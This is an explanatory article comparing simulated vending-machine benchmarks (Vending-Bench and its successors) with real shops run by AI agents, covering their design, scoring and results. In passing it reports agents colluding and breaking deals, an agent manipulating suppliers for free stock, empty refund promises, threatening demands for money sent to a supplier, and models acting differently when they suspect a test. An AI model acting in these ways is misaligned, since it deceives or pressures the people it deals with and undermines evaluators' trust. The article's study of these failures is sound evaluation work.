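# Simulated Business Tasks and Real Shops Run by AI Agents: How the Results Compare

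## Why AI agents are tested in both simulated and real shops

Since early 2025, researchers have put AI systems in charge of small retail businesses to find out how well they work unsupervised for long periods. Some of the businesses exist only in software, where a program simulates the suppliers, the customers and the passage of time, so months of trading take a few hours. Others are real shops that sell goods to paying customers. Most of this work comes from Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco and Stockholm that tests AI systems. Its best-known partner is Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The simulated and real businesses pose much the same task, so researchers can study how well results from one predict results in the other.

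### Agents and long tasks

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools, which are actions the program will carry out for it, such as sending an email, searching the web or changing a price. The model can then work towards a goal without a person prompting each step. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model calls one tool after another based on its objective and what has happened so far.

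A model's scaffold is the set of prompts, tools, memory and procedures around it. The same model can do well with one scaffold and badly with another, so a poor result may reflect the scaffold more than the model. Andon Labs therefore uses one simple scaffold for every model in its simulations. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, the company's founders conceded that even plain instructions might suit one model better than another for reasons no human would notice.

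Every model also has a context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. An agent that works for weeks produces more text than the window can hold, so it loses access to early events unless it has written them down and looks them up. In the original simulation, the agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history at each step (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the opening balance to the end.

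Shopkeeping suits this kind of test because each step is easy, but doing them all consistently for months is hard. The agent checks what has sold, orders more, sets prices and pays its bills. It has to keep track of each order for days until the goods arrive, and a false belief about the stock can spoil every decision that follows. Backlund and Petersson chose the task for this contrast. They cite John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that current models lack long-term coherence, the ability to keep a long task on course. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had earlier found that models gain much less than people do from extra time, but it had used very complex research tasks. When the task is easy, a failure late in the run is more likely to mean that the agent lost track of what it was doing than that it lacked the skill. In one common failure, agents assumed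 that a delivery had arrived on the morning it was due, found nothing to put in the machine, and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of checking again that afternoon, as a person would have done.

The task is long for this field. A slide from a talk by Lukas Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists the current simulation at 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer. Scoring in money also has a practical advantage, because a bank balance has no fixed upper limit. Many tests report a percentage, and once several models score 90% or higher, the remaining differences between them may be noise.

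Safety was another motive. Before it built the simulation, Andon Labs ran unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic among its early customers. Backlund and Petersson point out that many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require it to acquire money, so testing business skill is partly a way to detect risk early. The same skill would make agents useful to employers. Anthropic argues in *Project Vend*, its account of its first office shop, that the economic value of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help.

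### From the simulation to the high street

Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, its simulation of a vending machine business, in February 2025. The founders then wanted to try this with a real machine. They expected vandalism in a public place, so they pitched the idea to Anthropic, which gave them space in its San Francisco office. For about a month in the spring of 2025, a Claude model ran a shop there made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic called this "a logical next step" after the simulation.

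Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that to move from the simulation to a real shop, they reused almost the same code, replaced the simulated parts, and had a first version working in about three days. Because of this shared code, the two settings are easier to compare than most pairs of laboratory and field tests. The first shop was still partly simulated. Its email tool could not send messages to the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent. The simulation also used real information, since the agent searched the actual web for wholesalers and a second language model wrote their replies using facts about the actual companies.

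By late August 2025, the number of office machines had grown to seven, at AI companies and related businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts six models and more than 500 human users across them. In November 2025, Andon Labs replaced its simulation with Vending-Bench 2. According to *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the new version runs for a full simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. These additions made the simulation more like real trade.

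Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the office experiment, which expanded to vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London and used newer models and better tools. The report also covers a trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. In it, Anthropic writes that simulations "only get you so far".

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the shop's owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes its role as effectively that of a chief executive. The café's agent, Mona, went live on 18 April, according to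 Business Today (2026). Human staff do the physical work in both places.

Simulated tests continued alongside the real shops. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) covered a new round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year.

### What each kind of test can establish

The main advantage of a simulation is that researchers can repeat it under fixed conditions. They can't rerun a real shop with the same customers and a different rent. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times from the same opening balance of $500, and most runs took between five and ten hours. They could also change one condition at a time. With one of the cheaper models, they varied the opening balance and then the daily fee to see how each affected sales.

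The designers of a simulation have to decide in advance what it contains. The original simulation used a formula to calculate sales from prices, the day of the week and the weather. Its customers could buy less when a price rose, but they could not complain. The founders discovered how much this left out when they installed the first real machine. They had expected the agent to study which snacks sold and adjust its stock. Instead, Anthropic's employees wrote to it with requests for unusual special orders, which became the centre of the experiment. Axel Backlund told Latent Space that "humans are just out of distribution," using a machine learning term for cases unlike those a system has encountered before.

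Real premises also impose physical and legal limits. The café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, cited in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The founders said permits to sell food take about four months in San Francisco and two weeks in Stockholm, a wait that an agent cannot shorten.

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes the trade-off between benchmarks and real-world trials, with Project Vend and Andon Market among its examples. A benchmark, a standard test that scores every model in the same way, needs a task precise enough for a computer to mark. Developers can train models on any task that precise, so scores may rise faster than general ability. Benchmarks can also understate ability when an agent that could do the job is stopped by an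 incidental obstacle on a website. Real-world trials partly avoid these problems but have what the paper calls a "sample size of 1". Two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do, which makes such trials a poor way to rank models.

Real trials are also hard to control. During Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the models, instructions and tools, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases were not cleanly separated. Because several things changed at once, it is hard to tell why the shop's results improved. People also stepped in when the agents got into trouble, and Kapoor and colleagues note that such help makes it harder to distinguish what an agent achieved from what its helpers did.

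Another reason to use real shops is simulation awareness, a model's belief that its surroundings are a test. Backlund thinks current models are extremely good at working out that they are in a simulation. He is unsure whether a model that behaves ruthlessly when it believes it is in a game would behave better with real people, and he gave this as a reason to run tests in the real world.

Both kinds of test raise the question of external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. A learner driver who parks perfectly between cones in an empty car park may still fail to park on a busy street. The same doubt applies to the office shops, which are real but unusual. Andon Labs reports that people at most of its sites tried to trick the agents several times a day. This is useful for safety testing, but the company accepts that it may make the shops less realistic.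 An agent that gives away its stock to AI researchers might do better with shoppers who aren't trying to trick it.

The most important comparisons for judging how well results carry over from simulations to real shops are when agents break down, how much results vary between runs, and what real customers add.

A breakdown is a lasting loss of useful activity or of contact with the facts. For example, an agent might insist that its business no longer exists and ignore its customers from then on. Selling a product below cost is a bad business decision, not a breakdown. A problem that appears only after months of simulated trading could go unnoticed in a four-week real trial. But the same number of days can involve very different amounts of work in the two settings, because a simulated day passes when the agent has used enough tools or chooses to wait, while a real day lasts 24 hours however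 many messages arrive.

How much a single shop can prove depends on how much results vary between runs. In the first round of simulations, the model with the highest average earnings also had a run in which it sold nothing. An observer who saw only one run would have thought the model useless or ready for business, depending on whether it was the worst run or the best. A real shop provides only one run, with no indication of whether the result was typical.

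Real customers put pressure on an agent by asking for discounts, arguing, flattering and sometimes lying. The customers in the original Vending-Bench did none of this, so an easily persuaded model could still have scored well. Vending-Bench 2 is more realistic because it includes refund demands, but its customers' behavior is still based on what the designers thought a customer might do.

### Who produced the evidence

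Most of the evidence from both simulated and real shops comes from Andon Labs. The company wrote the simulations, supplied the hardware and software for Project Vend, stocked the shelves in San Francisco, and owns the two public businesses. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that it also legally employs the staff at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay.

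The company has a commercial stake in the results. Its main customers are AI developers, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, and its entry in Y Combinator's start-up directory, *Andon Labs*, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Petersson told Lichtenberg that, a year on, he doubted humans could do much better than the agent that ran Anthropic's vending machine. But Epoch AI cites his company's estimate that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 a year in the simulation, of which even the best models had earned only a small fraction. The two statements could both be true, since they concern different settings, but Petersson's remark about the vending machine is an impression from someone with a product to promote.

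Anthropic makes Claude, the model in its own office shops, and its employees were also most of the customers there. Kapoor and colleagues describe Luna as a Claude-based agent too. However, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café runs on Google's Gemini. Some of the office machines have also used OpenAI's models.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have both published results that embarrass them or their partners. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire its own AI shopkeeper. Andon Labs stated in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, and it has since described worse conduct in recent Claude models than in OpenAI's, although Anthropic is a customer. Such admissions deserve some trust. Still, a firm that tests AI for safety gains attention from spectacular failures as well as successes, and Andon Labs' founders say they choose projects partly by asking what would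 be fun. The stories that reach the public are therefore likely to be the strange ones, and they give little idea of how often ordinary sales went through without trouble.

There are few independent checks. Epoch AI's page republishes measurements from Andon Labs' public leaderboard without testing them. Most of the outside evidence comes from journalists, who have visited the shop and the café. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* also tried to persuade an agent to give away its stock.

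## How the simulated vending business works

An agent in Vending-Bench starts with $500, a vending machine and no stock. The program charges the agent $2 a day and ends the run early if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. If the agent bought and sold nothing, the fee would use up the $500 in 250 days. Backlund and Petersson set these rules for the first version, and Vending-Bench 2 kept them. The machine in the first version has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones.

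### One simulated day

Each simulated day begins with a report on what customers have bought and whether new email has arrived. The agent can then check its bank balance, look up its stock in storage, search the web, or read and write email.

Suppose the machine is running low on soda. The agent searches for wholesalers near its address and emails one to ask what it sells and at what price. The reply comes the next day. To place an order, the agent must send another email with the product names and quantities, a delivery address and the number of an account the wholesaler can charge. The agent gets an email when the goods reach storage a few days later.

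Goods in storage can't be sold until someone moves them into the machine. A language model can't do physical work, so the designers gave this job to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that takes instructions in plain language. The sub-agent has tools for stocking the machine, collecting cash, setting prices and listing what is in the slots. The main agent can look up which tools the sub-agent has, give it a job and question it afterwards about what it did. Backlund and Petersson meant this to resemble the way a digital agent would deal with human workers or robots. The main agent can learn the state of its machine only by asking the sub-agent for reports.

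The clock advances when the agent uses a tool, by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours depending on the tool, and another tool skips to the next morning. In the first version, a run had no fixed number of days but could last for up to 2,000 messages, roughly half of them from the agent and the rest from the program. A full run would cover 200 days at ten messages a day, but only 50 at forty. An agent that checked everything carefully therefore had fewer days to earn money than one that acted quickly, and differences in score partly reflect this. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, reaching day 222.

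Memory was the other main constraint, since the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, largely because the model reread that recent history at every step. The agent could save information in a scratchpad for free-form notes, a store that filed each fact under a label, and a database that could find notes close in meaning to a question. None of them had a set size limit. A person who played the simulation for comparison used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

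### How the suppliers work

When the agent emails a wholesaler, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes the reply, and the email never reaches the real company. The program first looks up the business with Perplexity, an AI search service, and gives GPT-4o the results along with the agent's email. If the agent asks for a product list, GPT-4o bases it on what the real company sells.

This method gives the agent a wide choice of suppliers without requiring the designers to write a catalogue for each, and it lets the agent ask questions and negotiate. The weakness is that the agent is bargaining with another language model, which may give way to a clever argument where a real wholesaler would refuse to sell below cost. Andon Labs recognises this problem. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* (2026), a machine-written summary of the second version's design, the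 company's discussion of the highest possible score includes the case of an agent that manipulates suppliers into giving it stock for free.

Only suppliers answer the agent's messages. One agent wrote to the FBI for help, but the founders told Latent Space that they had not programmed any reply from it.

### How the program calculates sales

The simulated customers are a calculation that the program carries out once a day for each product in the machine. When a product first appears, GPT-4o estimates three numbers for it, which the program saves and reuses:

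- The reference price is what customers expect to pay.
- Base sales are the number of units that sell in a day at that price.
- Price elasticity is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. It is normally negative, because people buy less when the price goes up.

The program compares the agent's price with the reference price, multiplies the percentage difference by the elasticity, and adjusts base sales by the result. It then multiplies by factors for the day of the week, the month and the weather, so a sunny weekend in June brings more sales than a wet Monday in February. A further factor depends on the number of different products. It rewards a good range and penalises an excessive one, with a maximum reduction of 50%. Written as a formula, the expected sales of one product are roughly:

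expected sales = base sales × [1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price] × day × month × weather × variety

Finally, the program adds random noise, rounds the result to a whole number and keeps sales between zero and the stock in the machine.

The numbers in this example do not come from Vending-Bench. Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of $2.00, an elasticity of −1.5 and base sales of 6 a day. The agent pays $1.00 for each can, and all the other factors are 1. At $2.00, the agent sells 6 cans a day for a daily profit of $6.00. If it raises the price by 25% to $2.50, sales fall by 37.5% (1.5 × 25%) to 3.75 cans. The agent now makes $1.50 on each can, but its daily profit falls to about $5.63.

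| Price | Cans sold per day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 8.25 | $4.13 |
| $2.00 | 6.00 | $6.00 |
| $2.17 | 5.24 | $6.12 |
| $2.50 | 3.75 | $5.63 |
| $3.00 | 1.50 | $3.00 |

The best price in this example is about $2.17, which earns only 12 cents a day more than the reference price. The cost of the soda matters far more. If the agent persuaded its supplier to halve the price to $0.50 a can, it would make $9.00 a day without changing what it charges customers. An agent that sets ordinary prices and bargains hard with suppliers will therefore earn more than one that optimizes its prices and bargains little.

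The other factors can hide this pattern from the agent, which never sees the formula. If a wet Monday reduced sales by a fifth, the 3.75 cans at $2.50 would become 3, and noise might turn that into 2 or 4. If the machine held only two cans, it could sell only two. The morning report lists purchases but not customers who found an empty slot, so a product that keeps running out can look like one that few people want. An agent has to compare many days to separate the effect of its price from everything else. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player did not notice.

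How closely these customers resemble real ones is uncertain, because the main numbers are a language model's guesses. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead built a simulator of 20 vending machines from six months of sales records, covering 99 real machines in China and 220,128 units sold. In the simulator, the products in a machine compete for each customer, fuller machines attract more people, and periods of strong or weak sales can last several days. When tested on eight weeks of sales data not used to build it, the simulator came within 0.7% of the total volume, although its errors for individual machines in individual weeks were much larger.

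Even so, Shi and colleagues had to assume how customers respond to prices and weather, and they did not check these assumptions against real sales. They chose elasticities equivalent to between −2.4 and −3.5, which would make customers considerably more sensitive to price than in the soda example. Price response is central to the demand models in both simulators, and both versions of it are based on judgement.

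### What Vending-Bench 2 changed

By November 2025, Andon Labs had redesigned the simulation using several months of experience with real machines. Most of the changes made it harder to obtain stock. Adversarial suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or attract a buyer with one offer and then substitute a worse one. Deliveries can be late and suppliers can fail, so an agent that depends on a single wholesaler may end up with an empty machine.

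The agent can't reverse a payment, so it must judge a supplier before sending any money. The lowest opening quote doesn't reliably identify the best supplier, since an honest one may start higher and come down further. In an example from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered a quote of $1.50 for a can of soda by asking for $0.50 to $0.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 a can. At vending prices of $2.50 to $3.00, GPT-5.1 would make 10 to 60 cents on each sale before the daily fee.

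Simulated customers buy from the agent but communicate with it only to demand refunds. The agent has to read each complaint and decide whether to pay.

Other changes dealt with faults in the test. Every run is now meant to cover a full year, so an agent no longer loses trading days by working carefully. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 for each simulated day. The longer run also means that an agent that sells nothing will go bankrupt before the end, because the daily fees for a year come to $730.

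The second version raised the memory limit to 69,000 tokens, with automatic removal of older text, and gave the agent better tools for notes and reminders. It also added prompt caching, which lets a model reuse its work on text it has already processed. The original scaffold was expensive to run without caching, and Backlund told Latent Space that it no longer matched the way people built agents.

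Vending-Bench 2 also simplified the score, which is now just the agent's bank balance at the end of the year. Backlund and Petersson had originally measured net worth, the sum of the agent's cash, any money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock. An agent that finishes with $300 in the bank, $50 in the machine and $150 of unsold snacks would have scored $500 under the old rule but scores $300 under the new one. The old rule gave full credit for stock that might never sell, and the first version's highest-scoring run had put its money into a growing store of products. To score well under the new rule, an agent has to collect its cash and run down its stock before the year ends.

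Andon Labs kept the first version's sales equations in Vending-Bench 2. After its months in real offices, it changed the simulated suppliers a great deal but the simulated buyers very little, despite what the founders had learned there about special requests. Apart from refunds, the formula described above still determines how buyers behave.

### Several agents in one market

Vending-Bench Arena uses the same business but places several agents at one location, each with its own machine and score. They buy from the same suppliers, can see what the others have in stock, and can email one another. They may cut prices to take customers from a rival, trade goods or make agreements. The founders told Latent Space about groups of four agents. In the round that Vending Times covered in August 2026, three agents wrote to one another under pseudonyms and had machines on a busy street in San Francisco.

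When agents compete, each has to respond to what the others decide, which the designers could not write in advance. Competition also makes scores harder to compare. The same model might earn a lot against weak rivals but little against one that keeps undercutting its prices, so its balance from one round is weak evidence of how it would do in another group.

### How much a good player could earn

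The score has no ceiling, so an agent could in theory become very rich by selling $500 tungsten cubes, talking suppliers into free stock or exploiting the sales equations. As a more useful yardstick, Andon Labs estimated that a competent player with a sensible strategy would make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $63,000. Petersson told Latent Space that this was the company's "best guess" for a decent human player and that the theoretical limit was higher.

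The strategy begins with about 60 days of collecting sales data, so the calculation covers only 302 days of the year. The player uses the data to find the best products, such as family-size bags of Doritos, and halves prices, presumably the ones that suppliers charge. At $206 a day, 302 days add up to $62,212, and the opening $500 brings the total to $62,712.

If the machine still has twelve slots, each has to make about $17 a day to reach the estimate of $206. Twelve slots like the one in the soda example would make $72 a day, so the average slot would have to make nearly three times as much. In the best run of the first version, the top earner was Red Bull, which sold six or seven cans a day. If every slot sold at that rate, the agent would need a profit of about $2.64 on each item. That is possible with large, expensive snacks bought at half price, but every product in the machine would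 have to be a bestseller.

It also requires the player to keep those slots full. At the Red Bull rate, a machine would sell nearly 80 items a day. In the instructions for its first office shop, Anthropic told the agent that about ten of each product fit in a slot and about thirty in storage. With the same capacity, a player would have to restock every day or two, order more goods at least twice a week, and have almost no late deliveries for ten months. Vending-Bench 2 includes late deliveries and supplier failures because real businesses have them.

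Some of the assumptions come from Andon Labs' real machines, but those machines sold much less. According to the Andon Labs safety report, the company's seven office machines had taken a little over $14,000 in total by late August 2025, in sales rather than profit. At $206 a day, one simulated machine would make more than that in 68 days. The comparison is rough, since AI agents ran the office machines and some had not been open for long. Still, it suggests that the simulated market is far more lucrative than an office, or that the estimate is too high.

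There is little evidence from human players. The one person whose result Backlund and Petersson published played the first version for five hours, with no previous knowledge of it, and finished 67 simulated days with $844, a gain of about $5 a day. Someone with more practice would surely have done better, and the strategy behind the $63,000 estimate allows two months for learning, but that figure is calculated rather than measured from a skilled player's results.

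The $63,000 estimate is still a useful sign that scores in the simulation could be much higher. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record average of $11,182 in the competitive version, less than a fifth of the estimate. Nobody has shown that a person can earn $63,000 under these rules, so the gap is not evidence that people are more than five times as good as AI at running vending machines.

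### What the rules leave out

The simulation has no customers who stand at the machine and argue about the price. Petersson said in his 2026 talk that it was practically impossible to fully reproduce the behaviour of real customers. Bad service also has few consequences in the simulation. In the Latent Space interview, one of the hosts pointed out that an agent could promise a refund, never pay it, and not suffer for the lie. A real shop that did this might lose the customer or get a bad review.

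The sub-agent is an unrealistic substitute for staff because it needs no hiring or scheduling, has no working hours, and never resigns. The published rules list no wage for it, so an agent can send it to the machine as often as it likes, using only simulated time. At the real office machines, Andon Labs charged the agents a fee for help with physical tasks. Shi and colleagues included a similar charge in AutoVend, where every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, or about $5. In one of their runs, an agent paid for a visit to add just four items to a machine that had made 5.14 yuan since the previous visit, a decision that would have looked like good service in Vending-Bench because the visit would have been free.

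Vending-Bench also has no theft, because goods leave the machine only when a customer buys them. The first shop at Anthropic relied on people to pay on their own, and a visitor recalled a security camera to check that they did. Vending-Bench's published rules don't mention food going off. In AutoVend, products expire 30 or 90 days after delivery, and the agent pays a fine of 1,000 yuan for every expired item it sells. This rule penalises an agent for ordering too much, whereas surplus stock in Vending-Bench stays in storage.

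An agent in the simulation can start trading as soon as its first delivery arrives. It needs no permit. One agent in the first version looked for the permits it would need at a new location, but the simulation had no way to provide them. A real food shop may have to pay rent while it waits for permission to open. The simulated equivalent of rent is the $2 daily fee, or about $60 a month. That may be reasonable for a machine in the corner of an office, but paying it doesn't show whether an agent could cover the lease on a shop.

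In the first version of Vending-Bench, an agent could use 25 million tokens without paying for them. The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 set a charge of $100 per million output tokens, which gives the agent a reason to be brief. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* puts the output of a run at 60 to 100 million tokens. At the stated price, that would cost $6,000 to $10,000, about as much as the leading agents had in the bank at the end of the year. The token count therefore probably includes text the models read as well as text they wrote.

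A flat charge also hides how widely the models' real prices vary. Shi and colleagues recorded what each model cost to run and found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the highest earner in AutoVend, cost about 80 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but increased the value of the business by only 2.9 times as much.

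## What repeated simulated runs found

When Andon Labs published the first Vending-Bench results in February 2025, some language models made a profit running the simulated business, but none did so in every run. By September 2026, the leading models earned several times as much and no longer collapsed partway through the year. In other researchers' simulations, agents in 2026 still gave up early or gradually became inactive.

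### The first results

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models five times each, and one person played once. The table gives final net worth, which includes unsold stock as well as cash.

| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
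| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

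Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average by a wide margin, but only three of its five runs ended above the opening $500. The other two ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful runs must have averaged about $3,375. o3-mini gained in four of its five runs, but by smaller amounts. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within a few days in four of its runs without selling anything, but one good run lifted its average above $500.

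The lowest scores make those runs look better than they were. An agent that sold nothing could still finish close to $500 if its run ended early, because the fee was only $2 a day and the score included unsold stock at its purchase price.

Most of the gains were also in unsold stock rather than cash. Of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one finished with more than $500 in cash. Vending-Bench 2 counts only cash, so the other nine would have made no profit under its rule, although an agent that knew the rule might have bought less stock. Dollar scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

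The human run shows that a newcomer could learn the task from the instructions and keep trading without a breakdown. It is weaker evidence of whether people are better or worse than the models. The player gained about $5 a day over 67 days. o3-mini finished with more on average, but its runs lasted roughly 107 days, so it gained about $3.80 a day.

A single run also can't show how much human results vary. Backlund and Petersson expected people to be more consistent than the models, partly because the player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they tried, but that is one person's opinion of their own reliability. The human has the highest minimum score in the table, but it comes from one run, while each model had five runs in which it could score badly.

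### How the runs broke down

Most breakdowns began when the agent wrongly believed that a delivery had already arrived. On the morning of the promised date, it told its sub-agent to restock the machine, but the goods often came later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent usually took the error as a sign that something had gone badly wrong and looked for someone to fix it.

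One extreme example is a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent couldn't restock, and it misread the rules, believing the business would fail after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It searched the web for emergency contacts, emailed an executive team that did not exist, and announced that the business had closed. When the program kept charging $2 a day, the agent concluded that someone was stealing from it and wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

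Whenever an agent replied without using a tool, the program sent a standard message telling it to continue its mission. Claude answered that there was no longer a business to run and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. Its later replies were written as criminal records and a declaration that the business was physically impossible. By its own count, the agent still had $476, which was enough to keep trading.

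Other models made the same mistake but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as text instead of calling them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku had paid a supplier $272.50 and checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived. It then emailed the supplier every day, cut the deadlines it gave them from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50.

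Few runs recovered from this state, but one by Gemini 2.0 Flash did. At message 245 the agent declared that its business had failed, and it gave no useful reply for more than 700 messages. Eventually it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. The character checked its inbox, and at message 1,081 it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. The agent asked the sub-agent to try restocking again and made some sales. Its circumstances hadn't improved; it recovered by rereading an email it had already seen.

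Every model used its tools much less after about day 120, partly because fewer runs were still going by then. But o3-mini also went through long periods in which it only waited for the next day. Its net worth began to fall at around day 150.

Lack of money doesn't explain this passivity. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting from one day to the next. When they raised the fee to $5, it did worse, and no run reached day 100.

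### Whether full memory caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson gave several reasons to doubt that the failures came entirely from the growing history of each run, even though language models often do worse when they have more text to take into account. The agents saw at most 30,000 tokens at a time, while the models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million. Failures caused by a growing history should also have come while the memory was filling up, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and o3-mini for 34.

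Across the nine models, the correlation between the day a model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped was 0.167. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

This correlation is weak evidence in either direction. With only nine points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, or from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory took 111 days to fill although its sales stopped after 25. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest results are identical for both net worth and units sold, as they would be if only one of its runs had counted.

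Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full memory caused the failures. An agent that does little each day takes more days both to fill its memory and to reach the point in its work where it goes wrong, so the two dates could be correlated without one causing the other. Averages also leave out what happened within each run, where the link between memory and failure would have to appear.

Another experiment varied the size of the agent's memory. GPT-4o mini ran five times each with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory, and did worse with more. Even with 10,000 tokens, its performance declined over time. If the agent had been failing because it forgot early events, a larger memory should have helped.

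The comparison of memory sizes is better evidence than the correlation because only the memory size changed, but it comes from one cheap model with highly variable results, and forgetting might matter more for other models. In seven of the nine cases, sales stopped after the memory was full and older messages had begun to drop out, and in five of those they stopped within 15 days. The conclusion in the body of the paper, that input length alone can't explain the decline, is sounder than the suggestion in its abstract that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. In the individual runs, the decline usually seems to start with a false belief about a delivery, which could happen even when the memory is far from full.

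### Scores in Vending-Bench 2

Gemini 3 Pro had the best average on the new version in late 2025, at $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the best average to $8,018 in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard in September with $15,515. A straight line through the successive records rises by $822 a month.

The leaderboard reports its scores as averages of five runs, while Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each of the three newest models. The table combines results from both.

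| Model | Average final balance | Published spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

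All of these are solo results, including the $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, which TechRepublic wrongly attributed to competitive play. Models earn less when they compete. In four Arena games against one another, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 (27% below its solo score), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 (12% below) and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930 (25% below).

GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human player would make. The models now cost little to run compared with what they earn in the simulation. Andon Labs paid $810 in fees to run GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year and $104 to run GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% as much as Astra.

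In February 2026, Andon Labs said that most AI systems were terrible at long-term coherence when it created the test, but that "the best models don't struggle with this anymore." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. According to the company, Claude Opus 4.6 stood out for business skills such as negotiating and setting prices. The leaderboard page supports this account, reporting that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, and find goods at good prices.

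The improvement may not be due to the models alone, since Vending-Bench 2 also gave agents more memory, better tools and clearer scoring criteria. Nobody has published a test that separates the effect of these changes from that of better models.

Newer models have not always done better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessors and made mistakes typical of much weaker models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also paid suppliers about twice as much and often left its vending machine mostly empty. In each run it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times.

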